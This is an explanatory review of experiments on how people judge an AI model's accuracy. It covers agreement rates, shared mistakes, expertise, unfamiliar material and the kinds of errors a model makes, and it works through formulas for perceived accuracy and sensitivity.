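A user who is always right can judge the model as well as one who is told the right answers. A user who is right 60% of the time learns almost nothing from 20 questions, because the standard error of their estimate of the model's accuracy is 55 percentage points. A user who is only guessing agrees with the model 50% of the time, however accurate the model is.

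Few people would do this calculation. A simpler habit is to treat the agreement rate as the model's accuracy, so that a model that agrees with the user on 56% of questions seems to be right 56% of the time. The estimation error is then

A − q = −(1 − p)(2q − 1)

This is negative for any model that is right more than half the time, unless the user is always right. The 80% model would seem 6 points worse than it is to the 90% user, 24 points worse to the 60% user and 30 points worse to a user who guesses. Sensitivity is also lower for less accurate users, since it equals 2p − 1. A user who is right 60% of the time would agree with a 70% model on 54% of questions and with a 90% model on 58%, and so would hardly see a difference between them.

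Overconfidence causes a similar error even in someone who uses the correct formula. If the user who is right 60% of the time believes they are right 90% of the time, they will infer from a 56% agreement rate that the model is right 57.5% of the time. They attribute to the model disagreements that mostly result from their own mistakes.

The formula also explains why it makes sense for users to focus on questions they feel sure about. If a user is right on 90% of those questions and 55% of the others, a one-point change in the model's accuracy shifts the agreement rate by 0.8 points on the first kind and 0.1 on the second. But this only helps if people are more accurate when they feel sure.

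### Three models with the same accuracy

Lu and Yin tested whether people judge models this way by varying agreement while holding accuracy fixed. They first had 315 people predict the outcomes of speed dates and say how confident they were. From 214 cases, they picked 20 on which people were confident and at least 80% gave the same answer. The majority was right in 14 of these cases and wrong in 6.

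They then wrote the predictions of three models, each right in 14 of the 20 cases. All three predicted equally often that the speed-dater would want a second date, so a difference in optimism could not affect people's opinions of them.

| Model | Agreed with the majority | Right where the majority was right | Right where the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 20 of 20 cases | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 |
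| Medium agreement | 14 of 20 cases | 11 of 14 | 3 of 6 |
| Low agreement | 8 of 20 cases | 8 of 14 | 6 of 6 |

Each of the 301 participants worked with one model. Depending on the group, participants' first answers matched the model's predictions in an average of 90%, 67% or 45% of cases, close to the levels Lu and Yin had planned.

People guessed that a model had been more accurate when it agreed with them more often. They also thought it was more competent, more reliable and easier to understand. These differences were highly significant, although the model's observed accuracy was the same for everyone.

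These opinions also affected behaviour. Participants then saw ten more cases, chosen because people felt unsure about them. All three models made identical predictions on these cases and were again right 70% of the time. People who had used the high-agreement model switched to its answers more often than people who had used the low-agreement one, by about half a standard deviation. The medium-agreement group did not differ significantly from either.

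Participants judged a model on cases they felt sure about and applied that judgment to cases they felt unsure about, which is risky if the model is better at one kind than the other. They also followed the high-agreement model more, whether it was right or wrong.

### When a model shares its user's mistakes

Participants rated the high-agreement model highest, even though it was of no use to a typical participant on the first 20 cases, because it was wrong whenever the majority was. Only the low-agreement model could have corrected all six of the majority's mistakes. But it also made six mistakes where the majority was right, so people would have needed a way to tell its good corrections from its bad ones.

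The formula for the agreement rate fails here because it assumes independent mistakes. If the user and the model tend to be right on the same questions, the chance that both are right is higher than pq by some amount c. The chance that both are wrong rises by the same amount, so

A = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) + 2c

A user who sees only A can't tell a high q from a high c. If their mistakes were independent, a model that was right 70% of the time would agree with an equally accurate user on 58% of questions. Lu and Yin's models agreed with the majority on 40%, 70% and 100% of questions. Someone who put these figures into the formula for q would conclude that the models were right 25%, 100% and 175% of the time. The user could tell from the last figure, which is impossible, that the assumption was wrong, but the first two look like ordinary results.

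Shared mistakes can also make the less accurate of two models look better. Suppose a user is right 80% of the time. A model with 90% accuracy and independent mistakes would agree with them on 74% of questions, while a model with 80% accuracy that made exactly the same mistakes as the user would agree on all of them. The user would prefer the second model, although it could never improve on their answers.

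Lu and Yin built their models to be extreme, so their results don't show how often real models share people's mistakes.

### What changes once users learn the model's accuracy

In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin revealed how accurate the model had been over the first 20 cases. The model had been right in either 50% or 80% of them and had agreed with the majority in either 50% or 80%, which made four combinations. Participants then did the same ten uncertain cases as before.

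People who learned that their model had been right 80% of the time relied on it more than people who learned that theirs had been right 50% of the time. How often the model had agreed with them no longer had a significant effect on reliance overall. If anything, people with an 80% accurate model relied on it less when it had agreed with them more often, though that difference was not significant on its own.

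Lu and Yin suggest that the accuracy figure told people something about themselves. If a model often disagreed with you and then turns out to be very accurate, you were probably wrong a lot. The agreement formula supports this explanation, because it works equally well in reverse:

p = (A + q − 1) / (2q − 1)

If people's mistakes are independent of the model's, someone who agreed with an 80% accurate model half the time would infer that they had been right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, while someone who agreed with it 80% of the time would infer that they had been right every time. The first person has much more reason to rely on the model. Agreement with a model that is right only half the time is uninformative about one's own accuracy, and it made little difference to how much participants relied on that model.

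People's opinions changed less completely than their behaviour. Among those who had read that their model was 80% accurate, those who had agreed with it more still rated it more competent, reliable and understandable. Agreeing with a model seems to have improved people's opinion of it even when they knew how accurate it was.

In a third experiment, Lu and Yin varied whether people felt sure or unsure about most of the cases where the model agreed with them, and about the cases where it disagreed. They expected people to rely on the model more when it agreed with their confident answers and less when it disagreed with them. The model was right in 10 of 12 cases and agreed with the majority in 8, and participants again got no feedback.

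Confident disagreement with the model reduced reliance on it among people who had felt confident in most of the cases where they agreed with it, but made no significant difference among people who had felt unsure in most of those cases.

People's estimates of their own accuracy may explain this. Participants who had felt unsure when they agreed with the model tended to think it was less accurate, but they also thought their own answers were less accurate. The gap between the two estimates followed the same pattern as their reliance on the model. People seem to have judged whether the model was more accurate than they were, rather than how accurate it was. Lu and Yin warn that people with little confidence in their own judgment may therefore keep following a model even after it contradicts them on the few things they are sure of.

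This experiment is the weakest of the three. Different groups saw different cases at the start, and their agreement with the model varied more than Lu and Yin had intended. To reduce this variation, Lu and Yin analysed only the 308 of 402 participants who had agreed with the model on at most eight cases. Excluding people because of their answers can undo the benefit of random assignment, since those who remain may differ between groups in other ways.

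### Stating the accuracy

Users who can't work out a model's accuracy can be told what it is. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) tried this with 281 people who decided whether to approve ten loan applications. Participants decided alone, then saw a system's advice and decided again. One group saw only the advice. A second also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third read the same figure with a comparison, such as that the system was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast or the punctuality of French trains.

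Neither the figure nor the comparison significantly changed how much people relied on the system or said they trusted it. The advice was right in 7 of the 10 cases, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 70%. People who saw only the advice scored 54%, those who also saw the figure scored 55%, and those who saw the comparison scored 48%.

The comparisons also had problems. Some participants knew nothing about French trains, while one thought they were highly efficient and so did not believe the comparison. Another did not trust weather forecasts and decided not to trust the system either. In a further experiment, 248 people each saw several comparisons, which also did not help them rely on the system appropriately.

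He and colleagues suspect that people understood the figure but overestimated their own ability. They did not ask participants how accurate they thought their own decisions were, so this remains a guess. But it fits a pilot study in which 20 people who judged the same kind of applications without advice were right only 43% of the time.

Agreement is misleading at that level of accuracy, because a user who is right less than half the time will agree less with a good model than with a bad one. If participants in the main experiment were as inaccurate as those in the pilot, and their mistakes were independent of the system's, they would have agreed with its advice in about 47% of cases. Those who trusted their own judgment would then have had reason to doubt the system's stated accuracy of 75%.

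The choice of 75% may also have mattered. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, only the figures of 90% and 95% increased reliance. People may already assume that a model is right about three times in four, so they would learn nothing new from reading "75%". The loan experiment was also designed to detect effects of moderate size and could have missed a small one. It is good evidence that this figure did not solve the problem, but it provides little evidence about how people would respond to a much higher or lower one.

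### Having users look for mistakes

He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, tried to make people better judges of a system by having them examine its mistakes. Their 234 participants decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. As in the loan experiment, they judged each review once alone and once after seeing the system's advice, which came with ten highlighted words as an explanation. They judged ten reviews, did a training exercise with eight more, then judged another ten. The system was right on eight reviews in each set of ten.

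In the training, most participants "debugged" the system by marking its advice as right or wrong and correcting the highlighting, and then saw how they had done. A control group judged the eight reviews in the ordinary way, without feedback.

Before the training, participants estimated on average that the system had been right on 5.8 of the 10 reviews, which was about 22 percentage points too low. The average was still 5.8 after the training, with no significant improvement in people's estimates. When participants who did the debugging disagreed with the system, they switched to its advice 28% of the time afterwards, down from 34%, and the accuracy of their final answers fell from 67% to 63%.

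The design of the exercise may partly explain why it didn't help. He and colleagues chose eight reviews, four of which the system got wrong, to encourage a critical attitude rather than to show how accurate the system was. Participants learned the right answers only for these reviews. Someone who generalised from them would have concluded that the system was right half the time, which is further from the truth than what people already believed. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that a training set with a typical share of mistakes would help.

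The low estimates are roughly what we would expect if people judge a system by how often it agrees with them. Across the experiment, participants' final answers matched the advice 66% of the time, and when their first answer differed from the advice, they switched to it 31% of the time. These averages imply that their first answers matched the advice only about half the time. Their estimate of the model's accuracy, 58%, was much closer to that rate of agreement than to the true accuracy of 80%.

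Participants estimated their own accuracy much better than the system's. They thought they had got about 6.5 reviews in 10 right after seeing its advice, and the true average was 6.4. He and colleagues suggest that people underused the system partly because they overestimated themselves. On these numbers, though, participants underestimated the system by more than they overestimated themselves. They believed they were slightly more accurate than the system, when it was much more accurate than they were.

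Lu and Yin propose a different kind of training, in which people answer past cases and then learn how well they did. Users would then know their own accuracy, which is the missing number in the agreement formula, but they still wouldn't know which mistakes they share with the model. The training also requires cases with known answers, and anyone who has those could measure the model's accuracy directly by running it on them.

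The quarter of participants whose final answers about which reviews were fake were most accurate also gave higher and more accurate estimates of the system's performance than the rest. Their own accuracy could explain this, because people who are right more often can better judge the system by how often it agrees with them. But the causation could also run the other way, because people who thought highly of the system would have followed its advice more, and that alone would have improved their scores.

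## Expertise and unfamiliar material

The hotel-review experiment left open whether knowing a subject makes people better judges of a system. A better test is to recruit people who already differ in how much they know about the subject. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) did this in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, where the subject was insects.

### Entomologists and novices

The analysis covered 111 of the 116 people recruited. Of these, 55 had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology, the study of insects and related animals. The other 56, mostly computing students, knew little or nothing about it.

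Participants reviewed 40 photographs of insects, spiders and similar animals, each with a label from a simulated classifier. The labels were right for 19 photographs, an observed accuracy of 47.5%. Some animals, such as a tarantula, were easy to identify, but others required training. For instance, the classifier mislabeled a metalmark butterfly as a brown argus butterfly.

Participants rated their confidence in each label, and after every five photographs they rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7. At the end they estimated its accuracy as a percentage. In each group, about half saw all the correct labels first, and the others saw all the wrong ones first.

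Novices significantly overestimated the system's accuracy whether they saw the correct or the wrong labels first. Experts tended to overestimate it if they had seen the correct labels first and to underestimate it if they had seen the wrong ones first.

The novices' trust ratings are better evidence than their overestimates that they failed to perceive accuracy, because the overestimates don't show whether they would have estimated a higher accuracy for a more accurate system. The labels went from all correct to all incorrect in one order and from all incorrect to all correct in the other, but the change in novices' trust from the first rating to the last did not differ significantly between the two orders.

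The experts did react to the errors. When the correct labels came first, their trust began high then fell, and 21 of the 28 experts in this group said so in their comments. When the wrong labels came first, trust began low and rose only slightly. Of the 27 experts in this group, 8 described an increase, 11 said they had distrusted the system throughout, and 5 said their trust had fallen, although the labels had improved. One noticed that the system got much better towards the end but no longer trusted it, because "the misidentifications it made were too scandalous".

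Someone who kept count would have ended with the same estimate in either order. The share of correct labels so far fell from 100% to 47.5% in one order and rose from 0% to 47.5% in the other, so the two groups had almost equally strong reasons to revise their opinions. The experts gave the early labels too much weight, whereas Sanchez had found that older participants reacted more to late errors. But the insect study showed all the correct labels either first or last, and a real system that mixed its errors with correct labels would probably mislead experts less.

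The design may also have made novices more trusting. Every photograph had highlighting over the parts that the team's entomologist would use to identify the animal, even if the label was wrong. People were told to consult the highlighting when they didn't recognise an animal. Because the highlighting was sensible whether or not the label was right, novices who followed this instruction had an extra reason to accept wrong labels.

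### Familiar and unfamiliar digits

Nourani and colleagues suggest that novices trusted the system because they could not identify its errors. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) measured how many errors people could identify. The same people judged both familiar and unfamiliar material, so the results can't be due to differences between groups such as entomologists and computing students.

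The 96 participants, native English speakers from the US, the UK and Ireland, judged a neural network's labels for 42 handwritten digits. Half of the digits were the ordinary 0 to 9, from the standard MNIST collection, and the other half were in Kannada, a script used in the Indian state of Karnataka. Participants first saw a typical image of each numeral with its name, so they could compare shapes even in Kannada. But they lacked a sense of how much a Kannada numeral can vary before it becomes a different one.

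In each script, the network labeled 12 digits correctly and 9 incorrectly. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that each label was correct. Ford and Keane counted a rating of 4 or 5 as accepting the label and 1 or 2 as rejecting it.

| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted | Almost 100% (1,140 of 1,144) | 90% (988 of 1,097) |
| Wrong labels recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |

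Unfamiliarity therefore worsened people's judgments of wrong labels much more than their judgments of correct ones. Haste probably doesn't explain this, because people spent about 15 seconds on a wrong label in either script.

The percentages seem to leave out ratings of 3, which makes people look more decisive than they were. If 96 people each judged 12 correct labels, there would be 1,152 ratings, but the table has only 1,097 for Kannada. The average rating of a wrong Kannada label was 3.15, so people probably often had no firm opinion.

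Each label also came with three similar digits from the network's training data as an explanation. Ford and Keane cite earlier experiments with familiar digits in which such examples made wrong labels seem less wrong. Participants might have recognised more errors without the examples, but this experiment had no group that didn't see them.

### How missed errors change perceived accuracy

If people estimate a model's accuracy by the share of its outputs that they accept, these rates determine how accurate it will seem. For a model that is right with probability q,

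perceived accuracy = q × (share of correct outputs accepted) + (1 − q) × (share of wrong outputs accepted)

For someone who always either accepts or rejects an output, the share of wrong outputs accepted is 1 minus the error detection rate. It is 23% for the familiar digits and 57% for the Kannada ones. This gives:

| Model's real accuracy | Perceived accuracy, familiar digits | Perceived accuracy, Kannada digits |
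|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 74% |
| 90% | 92% | 87% |
| **Difference: 40 points** | **31 points** | **13 points** |

These figures are illustrative, because nobody in the experiment judged models of different accuracy. The calculation assumes acceptance rates stay constant. But people might become more suspicious of a model after catching several errors, and a more accurate model might make subtler errors. Papenmeier and colleagues found that people's estimates of a model's accuracy can also differ from the share of its outputs they accept.

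The formula implies that

sensitivity = share of correct outputs accepted − share of wrong outputs accepted

Sensitivity is about 0.77 for the familiar digits and 0.33 for the Kannada ones. The agreement formula covers the special case in which a user who is right with probability p accepts correct answers at rate p and wrong ones at rate 1 − p. Such a user underestimates a good model. With the Kannada digits, people mostly accepted the network's answers when unsure, which leads users to overestimate a poor model.

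People overestimate a model's accuracy when the wrong outputs they accept outnumber the correct ones they reject. At the Kannada rates, they would overestimate any model that is right less than about 85% of the time and underestimate any model that is more accurate than that.

People with low sensitivity to a model's errors can still estimate its accuracy well if the model is rarely wrong. Someone who cannot recognise any errors and accepts every answer will think that every model is 100% accurate. That estimate is 50 points too high for a model that is right half the time, but only 2 points too high for one that is right 98% of the time.

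When sensitivity is low, people also need to see many more outputs to tell two models apart. To distinguish 70% accuracy from 80%, a perfect judge needs 290 outputs from each model. A person needs about 415 at the acceptance rates for familiar digits and about 2,100 at the Kannada rates.

With 12 correct labels and 9 wrong ones, the formula implies that people would accept 67% of the labels for the familiar script and 76% of those for Kannada. But their answers to the trust and satisfaction questionnaires after each script did not differ significantly. Perhaps people knew that they were unsure about Kannada and did not give the network credit for labels they couldn't check.

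### Translations

Machine translation poses the same problem in everyday life, because people use it mainly for languages they can't read. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C. Participants helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum. They read four of her messages with English translations, rated each translation as correct, unclear or problematic, and chose which of two pictures matched the message. The translations of the second and third messages contained errors.

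Some of these errors were visible in the English, such as "bristle instrument" for a string instrument. Others read naturally but changed the meaning. In one message, the woman had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, but the translation used the verb "write".

The 36 people who were highly proficient in Spanish noticed every type of error. The 353 with some Spanish noticed the awkward English but not the changes of meaning. The 63 with no Spanish rated faulty translations about as highly as correct ones, even when the English was odd. This is surprising, because English speakers had noticed the same oddities when Xiao and colleagues checked the materials beforehand. Museum visitors may have assumed that the Spanish was odd too. But each of the 63 saw only one type of error, so each comparison involved only about 20 people and could have missed a moderate difference.

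Partial knowledge thus helped with only some errors, and simply dividing people into experts and lay people would have hidden this. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of how Reddit users check legal advice from AI, similarly notes that "non-lawyers" range from newcomers to people with considerable experience handling their own cases.

When a translation error pointed to the wrong picture, people with little or no Spanish chose the right picture less often. Xiao and colleagues argue that these people relied on the translation mainly because they had no other way to decide, rather than because they believed it was correct. If so, their choices are weak evidence of how accurate they thought the translation was.

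### Medical advice

Lay people can easily read a language model's medical answers but find it hard to check them. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, an early language model, answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients' questions. Four physicians rated the accuracy of each answer as "yes", "maybe" or "no". By their combined ratings, 56% of the answers were high in accuracy and 44% were low.

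In one experiment, 96 lay people each read ten answers without knowing who had written them. They called 95% of GPT-3's high-accuracy answers valid, 87% of its low-accuracy answers, and 81% of doctors' answers. At these rates, lay readers would call about 91% of all 150 GPT-3 answers valid, although physicians rated only 56% as highly accurate.

Treating the low-accuracy answers as wrong gives a sensitivity of 0.08. Models that were right 50% and 90% of the time would then seem right 91% and 94% of the time, and a lay reader would need about 16,000 answers from each model to tell 70% accuracy from 80%. This exaggerates how poorly people judged, because many low-accuracy answers were not plainly wrong. An answer counted as low-accuracy even if one physician accepted it and the other three said "maybe".

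Lay people did much better in a later experiment. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people to rate the advice in 15 short chatbot conversations on chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and fever in children. The advice was accurate in ten conversations and inaccurate in five. People agreed that the accurate advice was accurate in 75% of ratings. They rated the inaccurate advice as accurate in 23% of ratings and inaccurate in 58%, and were neutral in the rest.

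Excluding neutral ratings, as with the digits, participants accepted accurate advice 85% of the time and inaccurate advice 28% of the time. This gives a sensitivity of 0.57, between the values for familiar and Kannada digits. An intermediate value seems plausible because most people know something about common symptoms. Participants' knowledge also varied by topic, since they rejected the inaccurate advice on heartburn 77% of the time but the inaccurate advice on chest pain only 42% of the time.

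The study's task was easier than judging a chatbot's advice in real use. Each symptom came up three times, twice with accurate advice and once with inaccurate advice, and participants could go back and change their answers. Even without medical knowledge, they could notice that one reply contradicted the other two. The inaccurate advice may also have been more obviously wrong than a chatbot's accidental mistakes, because an AI system wrote it on request. Denecke and Gabarron judged the accuracy of the advice themselves and did not have a clinician check it.

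One study found no significant link between people's confidence in understanding health information and their trust in the advice. Medical knowledge may still help people judge advice, since the study measured confidence rather than knowledge. The analysis also averaged trust across all 15 conversations, so someone who trusted good advice more and bad advice less than other people did could have had the same average as everyone else.

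### Learners and professionals

Most of the 25 people interviewed about ChatGPT for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (Gaba, Wall and colleagues, 2025) thought they could assess its accuracy on topics they were familiar with, while others relied on outside checks. But people often use chatbots to learn about topics they don't know.

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, studied 177 people learning introductory statistics with a chatbot that made planted errors. Participants also had an online textbook and a search engine, and they could earn a small bonus for reporting problems. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an account of the study from Li's university, learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25–30% of the practice problems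 right, compared with 60–66% for those who encountered none.

Some participants checked an answer only when it conflicted with what they already knew. This strategy works for someone who knows the subject, but a beginner will rarely notice a conflict and so will rarely check. Participants with less prior knowledge also lost more marks on the practice problems when the chatbot made errors.

The 15% figure may understate how many errors people noticed, since someone can notice an error without reporting it. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), an experiment on assistants that ask clarifying questions, people named the planted fault in 30–38% of faulty answers, depending on whether the assistant asked such questions, but later said they had noticed it in 40–50%. Even so, the fall in the statistics learners' marks suggests they believed many of the errors they didn't report.

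Learners who trusted the chatbot less reported more of its errors, but distrust alone doesn't make someone a better judge. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that people who trusted a chatbot did better when its answer was correct and worse when it was incorrect. In the formula, trust raises the shares of both correct and wrong outputs that people accept. It can therefore change how accurate a model seems without making people more sensitive to its accuracy.

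Professionals can also miss errors when an answer combines their own subject with one they don't know. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, gave ten marketing and sales professionals eight analyses of a television company's sales. A language model had written the code for each analysis and explained the methods in plain English. Every task carried a warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the three people who found the most shortcomings would earn a bonus.

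No flaw was obvious enough for all ten participants to catch, and each of them missed some serious ones. Most failed to notice that an analysis of sales spikes had ignored holidays, although seasonal demand is basic knowledge in marketing. Nobody objected when the model looked for the best advertising budget only among amounts the company had spent before, a mistake that people can recognise without knowing programming or statistics.

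Participants missed some flaws because of how the analyses were presented. In a second survey, Virk and Liu divided the explanations into separate steps. Eight of nine people then noticed that the model had tested only one price instead of a whole range, as the task required, compared with five of ten in the first survey. Most other flaws were not much easier to find. In many cases, participants had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it to a technical explanation.

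They were also worse at noticing what an analysis left out than at criticising what it contained. Doctors have the same difficulty. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes from recorded appointments, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions were harder to spot, because the reader has to remember something that isn't on the page. The doctors had an advantage most users lack, because they had been at the appointment and knew what the patient had said.

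Researchers judging answers about their own fields also draw on knowledge that outsiders don't have. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), all ten experts who evaluated a language model's answers about scholarly papers pointed out incorrect answers without prompting. Several noticed that the model had mixed up technical concepts or got basic scientific principles wrong. These comments show that experts can find such errors, but not what share they find.

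### When experts get the answer wrong

Most of these studies treat experts' judgments as the truth, which makes it hard to see when the experts are mistaken. Those judgments may depend on whether the experts know an answer came from AI. In a study by Shekar and colleagues, three physicians who knew which medical answers came from AI rated them significantly lower than doctors' answers for accuracy and completeness. Six other physicians, who did not know the source, found no significant difference.

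Knowing the source might not explain the whole gap, because the two groups of physicians may also have differed in other ways. But the three physicians who knew the source were among the four whose ratings had sorted GPT-3's answers into high and low accuracy. If they had rated some good answers too low, lay readers who called those answers valid were right.

People can sometimes recognise AI-generated answers without a label. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of advice on drug treatment from physicians and ChatGPT, evaluators at three levels of expertise recognised 99–100% of the chatbot's answers as AI-generated. The chatbot's answers had a median length of 186 words, compared with 77 for the physicians'. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, the two kinds of answer were similar in length, and lay readers could not tell them apart.

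Some questions are also so difficult that a single expert is an unreliable judge. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, physicians answered 90 medical questions that language models had written. They were right on 73% of the 30 questions that one physician answered alone, though with so few questions the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 86%. Two physicians answered each of the other 60, with a further decision to settle any disagreement, and the final answers were right on 92%. At least half of the language models tested were right on 94% of the 90 questions.

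Suppose a doctor is right on 73% of such questions and a model on 94%. They must disagree on at least 21% of the questions, and the model will be right in most of those cases. A doctor who counted every disagreement as the model's mistake would therefore estimate its accuracy at 79% or less. This doctor would underestimate the model by rejecting correct answers, whereas lay readers overestimate a model when they accept its wrong ones. Comparing the model's answers with the agreed answers of two doctors would allow a much better estimate, because agreed answers that are right 92% of the time could match the model's on up to 98% of questions.

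## Why some mistakes count more than others

Every mistake lowers a model's accuracy by the same amount, but some may matter more to users. A model can seem less accurate than another that is right just as often if its mistakes are easier to notice, take more work to fix or have worse consequences.

### False alarms and misses

*Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) compared two versions of an assistant that looked for meeting requests in emails. The assistant highlighted any sentence it classified as a request, and users could click the highlight to add the meeting to their calendar. If it missed a request, users had to notice it themselves and enter the date and time by hand.

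Each participant handled 20 emails with one of the two versions. Both versions got 10 of the emails right, but one mostly raised false alarms and the other mostly missed real requests.

| | Version that avoided misses | Version that avoided false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Requests found | 5 | 5 |
| Other emails correctly left alone | 5 | 5 |
| False alarms | 8 | 2 |
| Missed requests | 2 | 8 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
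| Precision | 38.5% | 71.4% |
| Recall | 71.4% | 38.5% |
| **Average estimate after use** | **70.9%** | **57.5%** |

The estimates come from 325 people. Before they started, both groups expected the assistant to be right about 75% of the time. Afterwards, people whose version avoided misses gave estimates 13 points higher than the other group's and were more willing to use the assistant. Kocielnik and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because designers commonly believe that false alarms bother users more than misses.

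They suggest that mistakes count more when they take more work to recover from. Users can ignore a wrong highlight, but to make up for a missed request they have to read more carefully and schedule the meeting by hand. The experiment didn't test this explanation, because it didn't vary how much work each kind of mistake caused.

A simpler explanation is the wording of the question. On the answer scale, 0% meant that the assistant never detected meetings correctly and 100% meant that it always did. Many people would take this as a question about recall, the share of real requests that the assistant found. Users of the version that avoided misses gave almost exactly its recall, 71.4%. Users of the other version answered 19 points above its recall of 38.5%, but they were right to give a lower figure than the first group.

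The two groups' emails also differed. Judging by the counts in the table, 13 emails contained real requests in the version that often missed them, compared with seven in the other. People using the first version therefore had nearly twice as many meetings to arrange, which may have lowered their opinion of it.

Both estimates were above 50%, although about half of the participants had read beforehand that the assistant was 50% accurate. In an earlier experiment, Kocielnik and colleagues gave 116 people a demonstration with four emails and then asked how accurate they expected the assistant to be. People who had just read the 50% figure still expected 68%, while the others expected 79%.

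Misses may also be less visible in ordinary use than they were in this study. Participants had to deal with every email, so they came across every request the assistant had missed. Someone who relied on the highlights might read only the highlighted emails and never find the missed requests. Kocielnik and colleagues give the example of a film recommender, whose users see the bad films it suggests but not the good ones it leaves out.

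### Easy, difficult and impossible cases

Papenmeier and colleagues' experiment with text classifiers used models that were equally accurate but differed in how difficult their misclassified cases were. Each text was a single sentence in which someone described a laptop or a jacket they wanted to buy. The researchers knew which product each writer had in mind, even when the sentence gave no clue.

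Fifty-four crowd workers labeled the sentences to measure their difficulty. All of them correctly labeled the "easy" sentences, such as one about pockets and a hood. About 70–80% got the "difficult" ones right, and 40–60% got the "impossible" ones right, which is about as good as guessing. One impossible sentence, "I am going to buy a new cheap one", described a laptop.

The main experiment had 225 participants in five groups of 45. Three groups saw the same 30 sentences (10 easy, 10 difficult and 10 impossible) with labels from a classifier that got 22 right, an accuracy of 73%. All 8 mistakes were on easy sentences for one group, difficult sentences for another and impossible sentences for the third. The other two groups saw classifiers that made no mistakes.

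| Where the mistakes fell | Labels that people accepted | Estimated accuracy | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 64% | 66% | −7 points |
| Difficult sentences | 79% | 73% | 0 points |
| Impossible sentences | 86% | 78% | +5 points |
| No mistakes, same 30 sentences | 89% | 82% | −18 points |
| No mistakes, 30 easy sentences | 99% | 95% | −5 points |

The estimates differed mainly because participants noticed some mistakes more than others. In each of the first three groups, 8 of the 10 labels on one kind of sentence were wrong, so a perfect judge would have accepted 20% of them. Participants accepted 21% when the sentences were easy, 58% when they were difficult and 67% when they were impossible. Some said they had agreed with the label when in doubt.

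Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that memory also played a part, because obvious mistakes are easier to recall and may therefore seem more common. Their data give this idea little support. If obvious mistakes had seemed more common than they were, the first group should have estimated an accuracy well below the share of labels they had accepted, but they accepted 64% and estimated 66%. They underestimated the classifier mostly because they had also rejected about three correct labels on the harder sentences.

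The other four groups gave estimates 4 to 8 points below the share of labels they had accepted. Papenmeier and colleagues think people remembered being unsure about some labels they accepted, and lowered their estimates somewhat because of that doubt. This would explain why a perfect classifier seemed only 82% accurate on the mixed sentences. The experiment may also have lowered the estimates slightly, since people were told to answer "no" in two attention checks that looked like ordinary sentences.

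People overestimated the accuracy of the third classifier, whose mistakes were almost all on impossible sentences, but this result depends on what counts as a mistake. Nobody could have known from those sentences alone which label was right, and some participants argued that both labels should count as correct. By that standard, the classifier made hardly any mistakes, and people underestimated its accuracy.

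### Judging AI by what humans find hard

Participants in that experiment didn't know whether a person or a machine had produced the labels, so the results don't depend on beliefs about AI. In *Human Learning about AI*, Raux and Dreyfuss (2025) found that people estimate an AI's accuracy to be lower after it fails at an easy task than after it fails at a hard one. They propose an explanation that does depend on beliefs about AI, in which people judge an AI's failures by how hard the tasks are for humans.

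This way of reasoning works well for people. Suppose a new assistant is equally likely to be good or poor at the job. A good assistant gets 99% of easy tasks and 70% of hard ones right, while a poor one gets 80% and 20%. A mistake on an easy task is 20 times as likely from a poor assistant, so the chance that this one is good drops from 50% to 5%. A mistake on a hard task lowers it only to 27%. If half of all tasks are easy, the assistant's expected accuracy falls from 67% to 52% after an easy mistake, but only to 59% after a hard one.

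The same reasoning misleads people if an AI's accuracy doesn't depend on how hard they find a task. Suppose a good model is right 85% of the time and a poor one 50%, on easy and hard tasks alike. Someone who thinks a model is equally likely to be either should expect it to be right about 67% of the time, and should lower that to 58% after any mistake. If they judged the model as they would a person, they would lower their estimate 6 points too far after a mistake on an easy task.

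In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether mistakes on easy tasks also make people use an AI tool less. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by a tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. The diagrams had three to seven boxes, and half had an extra complication such as a fork. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex. Before seeing each result, participants could win 10 cents by correctly predicting whether the tool would succeed.

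Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with prompts they wrote themselves. They would receive 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price for each diagram, and participants whose bid was at least that high paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them.

| Errors seen | Average bid | Bid if the tool's record were the chance of success |
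|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 30% | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 50% | $0.21 | $0.25 |

Participants bid significantly less after seeing more errors, but their bids fell by only 6 cents, when the tool's record would have justified a fall of 20. The bids are not a pure measure of how much of the difference in accuracy people perceived, because participants may also have doubted that they could write good prompts or disliked the risk of losing money.

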